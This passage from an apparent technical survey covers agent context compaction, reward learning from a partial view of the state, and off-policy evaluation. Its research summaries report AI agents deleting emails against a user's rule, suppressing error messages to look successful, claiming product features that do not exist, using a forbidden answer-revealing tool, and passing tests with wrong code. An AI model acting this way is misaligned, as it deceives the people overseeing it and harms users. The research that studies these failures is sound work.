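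The increase in violations also depended on the type of rule. It was 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit, but only 6 for rules against things models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Safety tests based on rules of the latter type would show little increase in violations.

Chen's summaries were deliberately short, so the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for everyday use. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88 to 23 per cent, and the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 per cent.

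### Steps that the summariser invents

A summary can also contain things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summary prompts from widely used agents and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. They then examined OpenClaw's summaries in tasks on simulated phone and web apps, using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Up to 67.7 per cent of the to-do items in these summaries had no basis in any tool output or earlier summary.

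Of 35 failed runs traced, 29 failed because the agent carried out a specific entry in the summary. In 15 of these, the entry had changed the meaning of the user's request. One user wanted to reply to a friend with only the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title, even though the original request was still in its input word for word.

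Min and Chen address this problem by having a second model check each entry for a source and delete any without one. Across two sets of tasks and two models, this raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The method relies on the agent keeping the original prompt, because the check also deletes entries that only restate the task.

### Storing rules apart from the summary

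Some loss is unavoidable. Tirmazi and colleagues model compaction as a game in which one person sees the history and sends a single message to another, who must use it to answer a question the sender could not foresee. They prove that the shortest summary with a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message with that error rate. Suppose a history contains 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, and the next question could be about any of them. There are $2^{1000}$ possible histories but only $2^{999}$ summaries of 999 bits, so at least two histories must share a summary. Those histories differ in at least one fact, and an agent asked about that fact will answer wrongly in one of them.

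Real summaries can fall well short of this limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses, and much worse than those from a same-sized Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose.

A rule is usually one sentence, however, so lack of space does not explain why summaries lose rules. The policies in Chen's tests averaged about 47 tokens. An agent can store them separately and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations returned to 0 for all seven models. The agents did not become overcautious either, completing 99 per cent of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90 per cent when the policy was in the full history.

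Someone or something must first identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message, copy any rule into a list, and attach the list to the summary. The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the inserted rules, depending on session type. They also asked the main model to choose between two actions, only one of which followed the rule. It chose correctly about 54 per cent of the time with the summary alone and 93 to 96 per cent with the list attached. Asking the summariser to look out for rules helped less, leaving retention below 40 per cent in long chats.

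Storing rules separately works only for rules that someone has stated. A user who has rejected three drafts for being too informal may never have written a rule that can be copied. A program that reads only the user's messages will also miss a policy in a document that the agent opened. Chen found that compaction erased policies from tool outputs and stored memories as well as from user messages. Policies in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, survived because the software did not compact that message. A list also needs a way to retire rules, or an agent that has received permission to delete may keep asking for it. The agent may also break a rule that is still present, as it did in the 13 inbox sessions where it deleted emails after the user had repeated the rule.

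### Files and longer windows

An agent can preserve its full history by saving it to a file before compacting. Salle and colleagues tried this, including the file's location in each summary. No model scored measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not report whether the file helped agents follow the rules, and there is reason to doubt that it would. An agent that has lost part of its code can detect the gap and search the file. But if the summary omits the rule about approval, the agent sees an ordinary task with an obvious next step and has no reason to search. The file still distinguishes this history from one without the rule, but the policy acts on the summary, which is the same for both.

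A longer context window postpones compaction, which reduces the risk that a summary will drop a rule. It can also improve task performance. In Min and Chen's tests on simulated apps, where compaction began at only a few thousand tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1 per cent of tasks with its full history and 76.8 per cent with OpenClaw's summaries. But single runs of Salle and colleagues' tasks already produce several hundred thousand tokens, and a session that continues for weeks will outgrow any fixed window.

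Models can also stop following a rule that is still in the context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session. Some required an action, such as including an incident number in every reply, and others forbade one, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 always included the number, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, even though the sessions never exceeded about 35,000 tokens. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

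These were older models, and a habit like using bullet points may be harder to suppress than deleting emails. The agent in the inbox experiment deleted nothing in 100,000 tokens before compaction. Still, Gamage found that repeating the rules during the session restored compliance, so a separate list of rules can help even when the agent never compacts its history.

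## Learning the reward from a partial view of the state

In every example so far, the reward was given. A designer can often write down a reward for a game or a delivery task, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate driving style. In such cases, developers use demonstrations, corrections or comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would value an outcome. The policy learns to maximise the reward model's output.

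If the reward model omits something that matters, or the person judging cannot see it, the learned reward can be wrong before anyone trains a policy on it. While merging states in the policy's input limits what the policy can do, merging them in the reward changes what counts as success, even for a policy that observes every detail of the ground state.

### A reward model that lacks a feature

Suppose a person rates how a warehouse robot handles parcels. Fast handling is worth 2 for a sturdy parcel and −6 for a fragile one, and slow handling is worth 0 for both. The person can see which parcels are fragile, but the reward model receives only the speed. If 80 per cent of the rated parcels are sturdy, the model learns an average value of $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 6 = 0.4$ for fast handling.

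The policy that maximises this reward handles every parcel fast and earns a true value of 0.4 per parcel. Slowing down only for fragile parcels would earn 1.6. Even if the robot has a camera that recognises fragile parcels, the learned reward gives it no reason to treat them differently. If only 70 per cent of the rated parcels had been sturdy, the average would have been −0.4 and the robot would have handled everything slowly.

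Learning from demonstrations has the same problem. A common model assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the option's value and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the better one. Suppose a person uses fast handling for the 80 per cent of parcels that are sturdy and careful handling for the fragile rest. At $\beta = 1$, a reward model whose only input is speed can fit these choices by making fast handling worth $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ more than careful handling for every parcel. It then treats the careful handling of fragile parcels as a mistake made a fifth of the time.

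In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use such apparent mistakes as a warning sign. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table. A standard method would adopt the objective that best fits the push, even if the fit is poor. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate $\beta$ together with the objective.

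Suppose the person could have made four pushes, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the best available objective, and made the one that costs 3. The probability of that choice is 0.2 per cent at $\beta = 2$ and 25 per cent at $\beta = 0$, so the robot infers a low $\beta$. At a low $\beta$, the push is about equally likely under every objective, so it hardly changes the robot's estimate of which objective is right.

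Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it considers so many objectives that one fits by accident. Only a large and varied set of corrections would then reveal the problem. In the parcel example, the speed data alone would never reveal it, because a person with a mild preference for speed would produce the same data.

The method also relies on the person reacting to the missing feature. If the person cannot see it either, a wrong reward can fit their feedback perfectly, leaving no misfit to detect.

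### A judge who cannot see a failure

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that developers widely use to train chatbots. A judge compares two outcomes, and a reward model learns to predict the choices. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two outcomes, the judge prefers the first with probability

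$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G_1 - G_2)}}$$

When the judge sees the full state, enough comparisons reveal the difference in total reward between any two outcomes. These differences determine the reward of each outcome up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time and a hidden failure brings the total to −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures more than open ones.

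The judge sees only the log, which looks the same after a hidden failure as it does when the agent stops after the drivers. A judge who considers both explanations equally likely values this log at $(1 - 5)/2 = -2$.

| Policy | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

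The learned reward ranks hiding errors first, although logging them is better. The agent already observes the failure, so giving it more information would not help. The judge would need to be more than 83 per cent sure that a failure was hidden for the learned reward to rank logging first.

The loss is only 0.5 here, but it can be much larger. If a hidden failure brings the total to −24, a judge who assigns it a 10 per cent probability values the policy of hiding errors at 4.75, when its true value is −6.5.

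In general, the learned reward for an outcome $\tau$ that produces the log $o(\tau)$ is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

where $B(\tau' \mid o)$ is the probability that the judge gives to outcome $\tau'$ after reading log $o$. This has the same form as the average that defines an abstract model, with the judge's beliefs as the weights. A judge who knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly would value each policy correctly on average. In the example, such a judge would know that the agent hides errors, value the ambiguous log at −5 and value the policy at its true 3. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic.

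### Looking better and paying to look good

Lang and colleagues define two failures, neither of which requires intent to deceive, using the judge's average errors about a policy's outcomes. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates outcomes, counting underestimates as zero, and let $E^-$ be the average underestimate, counting overestimates as zero. Relative to the true best policy, a policy shows "deceptive inflation" if its $E^+$ is higher and the judge values it more, and "overjustification" if its $E^-$ is lower and its true value is also lower.

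Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, since it raises $E^+$ from 0 to 1.5. The paper's example of overjustification is an agent that has installed Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success has a reward of 5 and failure −1, and we again assume that each happens half the time. The default log records only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can instead print a long confirmation, which annoys the user and lowers the reward by, say, 1.

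The table compares a sceptical judge, who puts the probability of success at 10 per cent when the log is silent, with a trusting judge, who puts it at 90 per cent.

| Policy | True value | Sceptical judge | Trusting judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Under the sceptical judge, the agent learns to print the long log, giving up 0.5 of true value to prove its success. Under the trusting judge, it learns to do nothing and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. Making judges more suspicious would stop the agent from doing nothing, but it would also lead the agent to print the long log.

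Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever the learned policy is worse than the true best policy and the judge prefers it, provided that each state always produces the same observation. The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its value to the judge. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the true best policy, so the judge's net error, $E^+ - E^-$, must be higher by at least as much as $J$ is lower. Either $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

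### When the true reward can be recovered

A designer who knows the judge's beliefs can try to work backwards from the comparisons to the true reward. This fails if two different reward functions would lead to the same comparisons. Let $D(\tau)$ be the difference between the total rewards that two such functions give to outcome $\tau$. Apart from a constant, the judge's choices cannot distinguish them if, for every log $o$,

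$$\sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\, D(\tau) = 0$$

The true total reward can therefore be recovered, up to a constant, if and only if no nonzero $D$ that comes from rewards on individual states satisfies this condition.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge considers both equally likely, comparisons determine only the average of the two totals, which is 11. The totals could be 11 and 11, or 7 without suppression and 15 with it. In the second case, hiding errors would be worth $0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 5 = 5$ and logging them only 1.5. Even a learner with a perfect model of the judge might therefore choose to hide errors.

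In the NumPy example, the true reward can be recovered because rewards add up over states. Two logs with the same NumPy error, one with Python installed and one without, differ in value by the value of having Python. This gives the value of stopping after Python, which can be combined with the judge's known beliefs to find the value of a silent success.

Lang and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated judge in four settings where ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy. Taking the judge's beliefs into account led to the optimal policy in three of them. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons in that setting did not determine the true reward. They also proved that where the reward is recoverable, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

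Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model a judge's beliefs about a few features the judge cares about, because real judges do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Each outcome has a list of feature strengths, and its reward is a weighted sum of those strengths. Each observation leads the judge to believe in some list of strengths. Lang and Forré prove that the true reward is recoverable if every possible outcome's list is a linear combination of lists, each of which the judge believes after some observation.

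Suppose an agent tidies folders, and the two features are a tidy folder and the loss of a needed file. In one log, the judge believes that the folder is tidy and nothing is missing, and rates it 10. In another, the judge also believes the folder is tidy but gives the loss of a needed file a strength of one half, and rates it 4. The loss then has a weight of −12, so a tidy folder with a lost file is worth −2, even if the judge has never recognised such a case. But if no log makes the judge suspect a loss, the ratings are consistent with any weight for it.

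The designer may not know which features the judge uses. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features can work equally well if it can represent every reward and judgement that the true set allows, and if the feedback still determines the reward. They suggest taking such features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but report no experiments on this.

### Judges who lack time or facts

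A judge can have access to everything and still see only part of it because time is short. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. Training the models with human feedback raised approval rates by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

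Other judges lack facts that only emerge later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see every product's features, but the simulated customer could not. When the customer rated the assistant at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but the true value of the purchases fell. Some assistants learned to claim that a television had a feature it lacked.

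To fix this, they simulate what happens after the purchase and show the judge the result before asking for a rating. The simulation does not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. They tested the trained assistants on 200 people. The true value of an outcome was −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

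| Measure | Rated after the conversation | Rated after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both assistants, so a company that measured only this would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Shopping has a clear outcome that is easy to simulate, but Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of consequences to need more elaborate simulations.

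For agents that use tools, the hidden part of the state is often how they reached a result. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer search questions and gave them a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. Rewarding only task success raised use of the tool from under 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

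An assistant may also withhold information to learn what a person wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant working towards the person's own goals can benefit from interfering with what the person observes, because the person's choices may then reveal their preferences. This incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can communicate their preferences directly.

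### Objectives that omit attributes

Sometimes a designer deliberately leaves something out of the objective because it is too hard to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising such an incomplete objective must do harm. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and true utility increases with each of them. A resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute, limits how much of all the attributes the world can have at once. The system receives a proxy objective that increases with each of the $J < L$ attributes it includes and ignores the rest. The system keeps improving the proxy until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

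Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and so improve the proxy.

The second theorem gives the condition under which reaching the minimum is a disaster. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is because the system can improve on even the highest proxy value in the set by sacrificing more of an omitted attribute, and any feasible state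 with a higher proxy value has utility below $u$. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some proxy that a system can optimise fully without such a loss.

Their example is a content recommendation system. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the omitted two start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below 0.

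| Each included attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises at first, even though the omitted attributes are already falling, and then drops below its starting point. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. A team that stopped the trial at the second row would conclude that the proxy worked.

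### Features that move together

Omitting a feature may do little or no harm when that feature moves together with an included one. If higher engagement always brought greater well-being, a system that maximised engagement would improve both. The theorems assume that the system can lower any attribute without lowering the others, so the proof no longer works where some mechanism makes this impossible in every state the system can reach.

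A correlation in past data does not establish such a mechanism. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and gets a reward of 1 for each program that passes two simple tests. Sixty programs are correct and pass, 30 are wrong and fail, and 10 are wrong but pass because they handle only the test cases. The correlation between passing and being correct is 0.8. Both kinds of passing program get the same reward, so training may make either kind more common. If programs that handle only the test cases are easier to produce, the average reward can rise from 0.7 to 1 while the share of correct programs falls from 60 per cent to 0.

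Wen and colleagues used a reward of this kind for programming, because their judges mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Its correlation with the judges' ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between judges. After training, the models wrote more programs that passed the judges' tests but were partly wrong.

When two features always move together in the training data, a reward model may also attribute the reward to the wrong one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so "reach the coin" and "run to the right" fit the data equally well. A single level with the coin on the left could distinguish the two goals, whereas more levels with the coin on the right could not.

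*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and a partial view of the state all make mistakes in the learned reward worse. Optimising the mistaken reward then drives the policy away from the situations in the reward model's training data and towards situations where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. A reward model can therefore predict held-out comparisons accurately and still fail once a policy starts to maximise it.

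The reply is better supported when the changes are small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility rises near the starting point if the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and if the system sacrifices omitted attributes only to improve included ones. In the recommendation example, raising revenue or engagement from 1 adds seven times as much utility per unit of resources as raising diversity or well-being from 7. When all four are at 5, raising any of them adds the same amount, and beyond that point raising diversity or well-being, which the proxy omits, adds more.

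They therefore propose that a person revise the proxy regularly, before the system has moved far. To know when, the person has to see how diversity and well-being are changing, but the designer may have left these out because they were hard to measure.

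## Evaluating a policy from recorded data

A hospital can't give patients untested doses just to see how well a new policy works, so it has to estimate the policy's value from records of how doctors treated earlier patients. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation because the records come from one policy (the behaviour policy, here the doctors' own) but are used to evaluate another (the target policy).

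The estimate of a policy's value depends on how the analyst describes each patient, and analysts often reuse the description they used to learn the policy. If grouping different patients into one state biased the learning, it can then bias the evaluation in the same direction.

### Three ways to estimate a value

Importance sampling reweights the recorded cases so that they resemble cases treated under the target policy:

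$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{b(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward in case $i$, and $\pi$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the target policy and the behaviour policy give to the recorded action. If doctors gave a certain dose to one patient in ten and the target policy always gives it, each patient who received it counts ten times. Hospital records don't contain $b$, so analysts have to estimate it. They can, for example, count how often doctors chose each action in each abstract state, in which case the estimate depends on which states were merged.

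Because the ratios multiply, long records are a problem. If doctors follow the target policy's recommendation half the time, only about one 13-step record in 8,000 follows it throughout, and every other record gets a weight of zero. Weighted versions of the method divide by the sum of the weights instead of $N$, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

Fitted Q-evaluation works like Q-learning without the maximum. It repeatedly sets $Q(x,a)$ to the average of

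$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid x')\, Q(x',a')$$

over the recorded trials of $a$ in $x$, so all the ground states in $x$ share one value. The third approach counts transitions between abstract states, builds the weighted model described earlier, and computes the target policy's value in it.

Doubly robust methods combine these approaches by starting from fitted values or a model and adding an importance-weighted average of their errors. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the weights or the fitted values are correct.

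### Severe and mild cases

Merging mild and severe cases made a helpful drug look harmful in the earlier sepsis example, and the same kind of merge can mislead an evaluation. Suppose again that half of all patients are severely ill. With treatment, 60 per cent of severe cases survive, and without it 40 per cent. For mild cases, the figures are 95 and 90 per cent. Doctors treat 90 per cent of severe cases but only 10 per cent of mild ones. The records of 2,000 patients then look like this:

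| Group | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| Merged | 1,000 | 635 | 1,000 | 850 |

If the state omits severity, survival appears to be 63.5 per cent with treatment and 85 per cent without it, so the learned policy is "never treat".

The team evaluates this policy on the same merged state. Half the patients went untreated, so importance sampling gives each of them a weight of 2 and estimates survival at $2 \times 850 / 2{,}000$, or 85 per cent. Fitted Q-evaluation and the learned model also give 85 per cent, the survival rate among untreated patients. The doubly robust estimate starts at 85 per cent and adds a correction of zero, because the errors around an average cancel out. By all four estimates, the new policy beats the doctors, whose patients had a survival rate of 74.25 per cent.

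If no one were treated, 40 per cent of patients with severe cases and 90 per cent of those with mild cases would survive, or 65 per cent overall.

| Policy | Estimated survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 85% | 65% |
| Doctors' own choices | 74.25% | 74.25% |
| Treat a random half | 74.25% | 71.25% |
| Always treat | 63.5% | 77.5% |

The estimates rank the best policy last and the worst first. The doctors' result is correct because it is the average of the records, and this correct result makes the comparison look reliable.

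The usual safeguards don't catch this error when the evaluator uses the same state representation as the policy, because the evaluator also lacks the information that the representation leaves out. A held-out set of patients treated by the same doctors would give the same 85 per cent. With 2,000 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 87 per cent, and more patients would only narrow it around the wrong number.

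If the evaluator can see severity, the estimate is correct. Doctors left 10 per cent of severe cases untreated, so each of those patients has a weight of 10, while each untreated mild case has a weight of 1.11. The estimate is $(10 \times 40 + 1.11 \times 810)/2{,}000$, or 65 per cent.

Severity is a confounder here because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues warn that no statistical test can establish that the data contain every confounder, and that compressing the data can discard a recorded confounder.

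### When merged states give the right answer

Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States*, give two conditions for evaluating a policy on merged states. First, the target policy must choose each action with the same probability in all states that share an abstract state. Second, the merged process must be Markov. They warn that estimates can be heavily biased if the second condition fails.

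These conditions are not enough if one checks the second only on the doctors' records. For example, "never treat" satisfies the first condition. If every patient is a separate case with a single decision, there is no history, so the second condition holds too, but the estimate is still wrong by 20 percentage points.

The two kinds of merge that Hao and colleagues build are stricter. One is bisimulation. The other requires that the behaviour policy choose each action with the same probability in all the merged states, and that the previous action and abstract state give no information about which of those states the patient is in. Merging severe and mild cases fails the first test because their survival rates differ, and the second because their treatment rates differ.

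*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves exactly which merges are safe for a single decision when the analyst assumes nothing about outcomes. For each action the evaluation involves, the ratio of the target policy's probability to the behaviour policy's must be the same in all merged cases. Under "never treat", the ratio for withholding treatment is 10 in severe cases and 1.11 in mild ones, so merging them is unsafe. The doctors' own policy has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so any merge is safe for evaluating it. If a trial had assigned treatment by a coin flip, merging severe and mild cases would also be safe for every policy that ignores severity.

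Knowing how doctors behave does not repair a merge that fails. Suppose an analyst knows that doctors leave 10 per cent of severe cases and 90 per cent of mild cases untreated, but the records don't show who was severe. Since half of all patients went untreated, half must have been severe. Let $s$ and $m$ be the unknown survival rates of untreated severe and mild cases. The records show only that

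$$0.05\,s + 0.45\,m = 0.425$$

The value of never treating is $(s+m)/2$, which can range from 47 per cent (when $s = 0$) to 92 per cent (when $s = 1$). The doctors' 74.25 per cent lies inside this range, so we cannot tell from such records, however many we have, which policy is better. For other patients treated at the same rates, the formula of Lee and colleagues allows a range as wide as 80 percentage points.

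The problem also arises outside medicine. Lee and colleagues mention a public dataset from Yahoo's news page in which the company reduced each user's 1,193 features to six. Researchers who use the dataset to evaluate recommendation policies have only those six features.

*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) studies longer sequences of decisions where the behaviour policy depends on an unrecorded factor. In general, the records don't determine the target policy's value, but they may if they contain two proxies for the hidden factor. Once the hidden factor is known, one proxy must have no further link to the treatment, and the other must have no further link to the outcome under a given treatment. This could help when severity left traces in the records, but arguing that those traces meet the requirements takes medical knowledge.

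### How merging can reduce error

Suppose the two groups are equally ill patients on two different wards, rather than severe and mild cases. Without treatment, 65 per cent of patients on either ward survive. Doctors leave 10 per cent of patients untreated on one ward and 90 per cent on the other.

An evaluator that keeps the wards separate uses weights of 10 and 1.11, as before. The estimate for "never treat" is correct on average, but half of it rests on the 100 untreated patients from the first ward. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative, is

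$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{11{,}111} = 360$$

Merging the wards gives all 1,000 untreated patients a weight of 2, so the effective sample size rises to 1,000. The standard error falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and the estimate stays correct because the ward has no effect on survival. (The merge fails the test of Lee and colleagues, which covers the case where nobody can assume this.)

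Merging the wards reduces variance more as the record gets longer. The variance of importance sampling depends on the average squared weight, which is 5.6 for one such decision with the wards separate and 2 with them merged. For five independent decisions in a row, the averages are about 5,300 and 32.

Merging severe and mild cases also raises the effective sample size from 360 to 1,000. An analyst who uses this standard check to choose between the two descriptions will prefer the merged one, which is wrong by 20 points.

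Hao and colleagues prove that merging states further generally reduces the error of all the main estimators, as long as the merge is valid. (They call a more compressed state space "finer", the opposite of the usual meaning.) They tested this on two Atari games and two simple control tasks, and added nearly 300 irrelevant variables to the state in each control task. Fitted Q-evaluation had larger errors on the full state than on any of the compressed states. Their method, which alternates between the two kinds of merge, had the smallest error in most cases in three of the four tasks.

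In these tests, the behaviour policy was the target policy with some random actions added, so no hidden severity could confound the results. The proofs also leave out the error from learning the abstraction.

### Merging the model but not the weights

*Abstract Reward Processes* (Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) shows that almost any grouping of states can give a correct estimate if the weights still come from the detailed state. The method builds a separate small model for each target policy. Each model contains only the probability $P(z,z')$ of moving from group $z$ to group $z'$ and the reward $R(z)$ in each group, both averaged over the detailed states that the target policy would visit. It has no actions.

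Such a model can get the order of events wrong, but it gives the correct total reward. Let $n(z)$ be the number of visits to group $z$ that the target policy makes on average in an episode, and $\eta(z)$ the chance of starting there. Every visit is either a start or an arrival from some group, so

$$n(z') = \eta(z') + \sum_z n(z)\,P(z,z'), \qquad J = \sum_z n(z)\,R(z)$$

The true visit counts satisfy the first equation however coarse the groups are, and the second turns them into the policy's value $J$.

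To estimate $P$ and $R$ from another policy's records, Chaudhari and colleagues weight every recorded step by the product of the probability ratios so far, calculated in the ground states. In the severity example, the merged state's average reward becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 40 + 1.11 \times 810}{10 \times 100 + 1.11 \times 900} = 65\%$$

The weights separate severe from mild cases, even though the model does not. For any finite set of groups, the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate if the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probability for each recorded action, and if the behaviour policy has some minimum chance above zero of taking any action that the target policy might take.

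Multiplying the ratios over a whole record brings back the high variance of importance sampling. To avoid this, the method can multiply only the last few ratios, which causes no lasting bias if the last few groups are enough to predict the next one. In a sepsis simulator, the best version used 16 groups instead of 747 states and had about a tenth of the error of the best rival method. Across three tasks and several sample sizes, the best version beat all rivals in all 12 comparisons, and the median version did so in seven.

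The team picked the best version of the method by comparing each version with the true value, which a hospital doesn't have. They know of no reliable way to pick one without it. When Hao and colleagues tested the method, it did best on one of their four tasks and worst on the other three.

A recommendation system can log the probability of each action it takes, but doctors don't. If the records omit severity, an analyst will estimate that every patient had a 50 per cent chance of treatment, and the method will again return 85 per cent.

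Even with the right variables, the probabilities are hard to estimate. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a simple navigation task, an average error of 0.06 in these probabilities could change the estimated value by more than 50 per cent. A small error matters most for rare actions. Estimating a probability of 0.10 as 0.16 reduces a weight from 10 to 6.25. When weights are multiplied over two steps, making the same error twice reduces their product from 100 to 39.

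They then fitted several models to sepsis records and compared the predicted dose probabilities with how doctors had treated similar patients. A neural network put about 21 percentage points of probability on the wrong doses for the least severe cases and 43 for the most severe. A simpler method that averages over the most similar patients did better, with 13 and 20 points.

### Right about the best policy, wrong about others

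A merge can preserve the best policy and still give the wrong value for the policies one wants to compare it with. Merging severe and mild cases is an extreme example. Treatment is best for both, so the merge belongs to the best-action-only class. The merged states can still express the optimal policy, "always treat", but it gets the lowest estimated value of any policy.

Stricter classes keep the value estimate correct for the optimal policy but not for other policies. Suppose two equally common states share an abstract state. In both, action $b$ gives a reward of 7 and ends the episode. In the first state, action $a$ gives 10 and ends the episode. In the second, $a$ gives 0 and leads to a third state, where action $c$ gives 10, action $d$ gives 0, and both end the episode. Without discounting, the optimal Q-values in both states are 10 for $a$ and 7 for $b$, so this abstraction belongs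 to the optimal Q-values class. Planning and Q-learning both find the optimal policy, "$a$, then $c$", and correctly value it at 10.

Now suppose $c$ is unavailable at one hospital, and the team wants to know whether "$a$, then $d$" is better than $b$. The true value of "$a$, then $d$" is 5, the average of 10 and 0, and $b$ is worth 7. If the people who produced the data could tell the first two states apart, and 90 per cent of the trials of $a$ took place in the first, the model's estimate for "$a$, then $d$" is 9, which wrongly ranks it above $b$.

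Hao and colleagues point out that merging states with the same optimal policy or the same optimal Q-values does not guarantee that the process stays Markov. Bisimulation is safe for evaluating a policy from recorded data, because merged states have equal Q-values under every policy that the merged representation can express.

### How much data an evaluation needs

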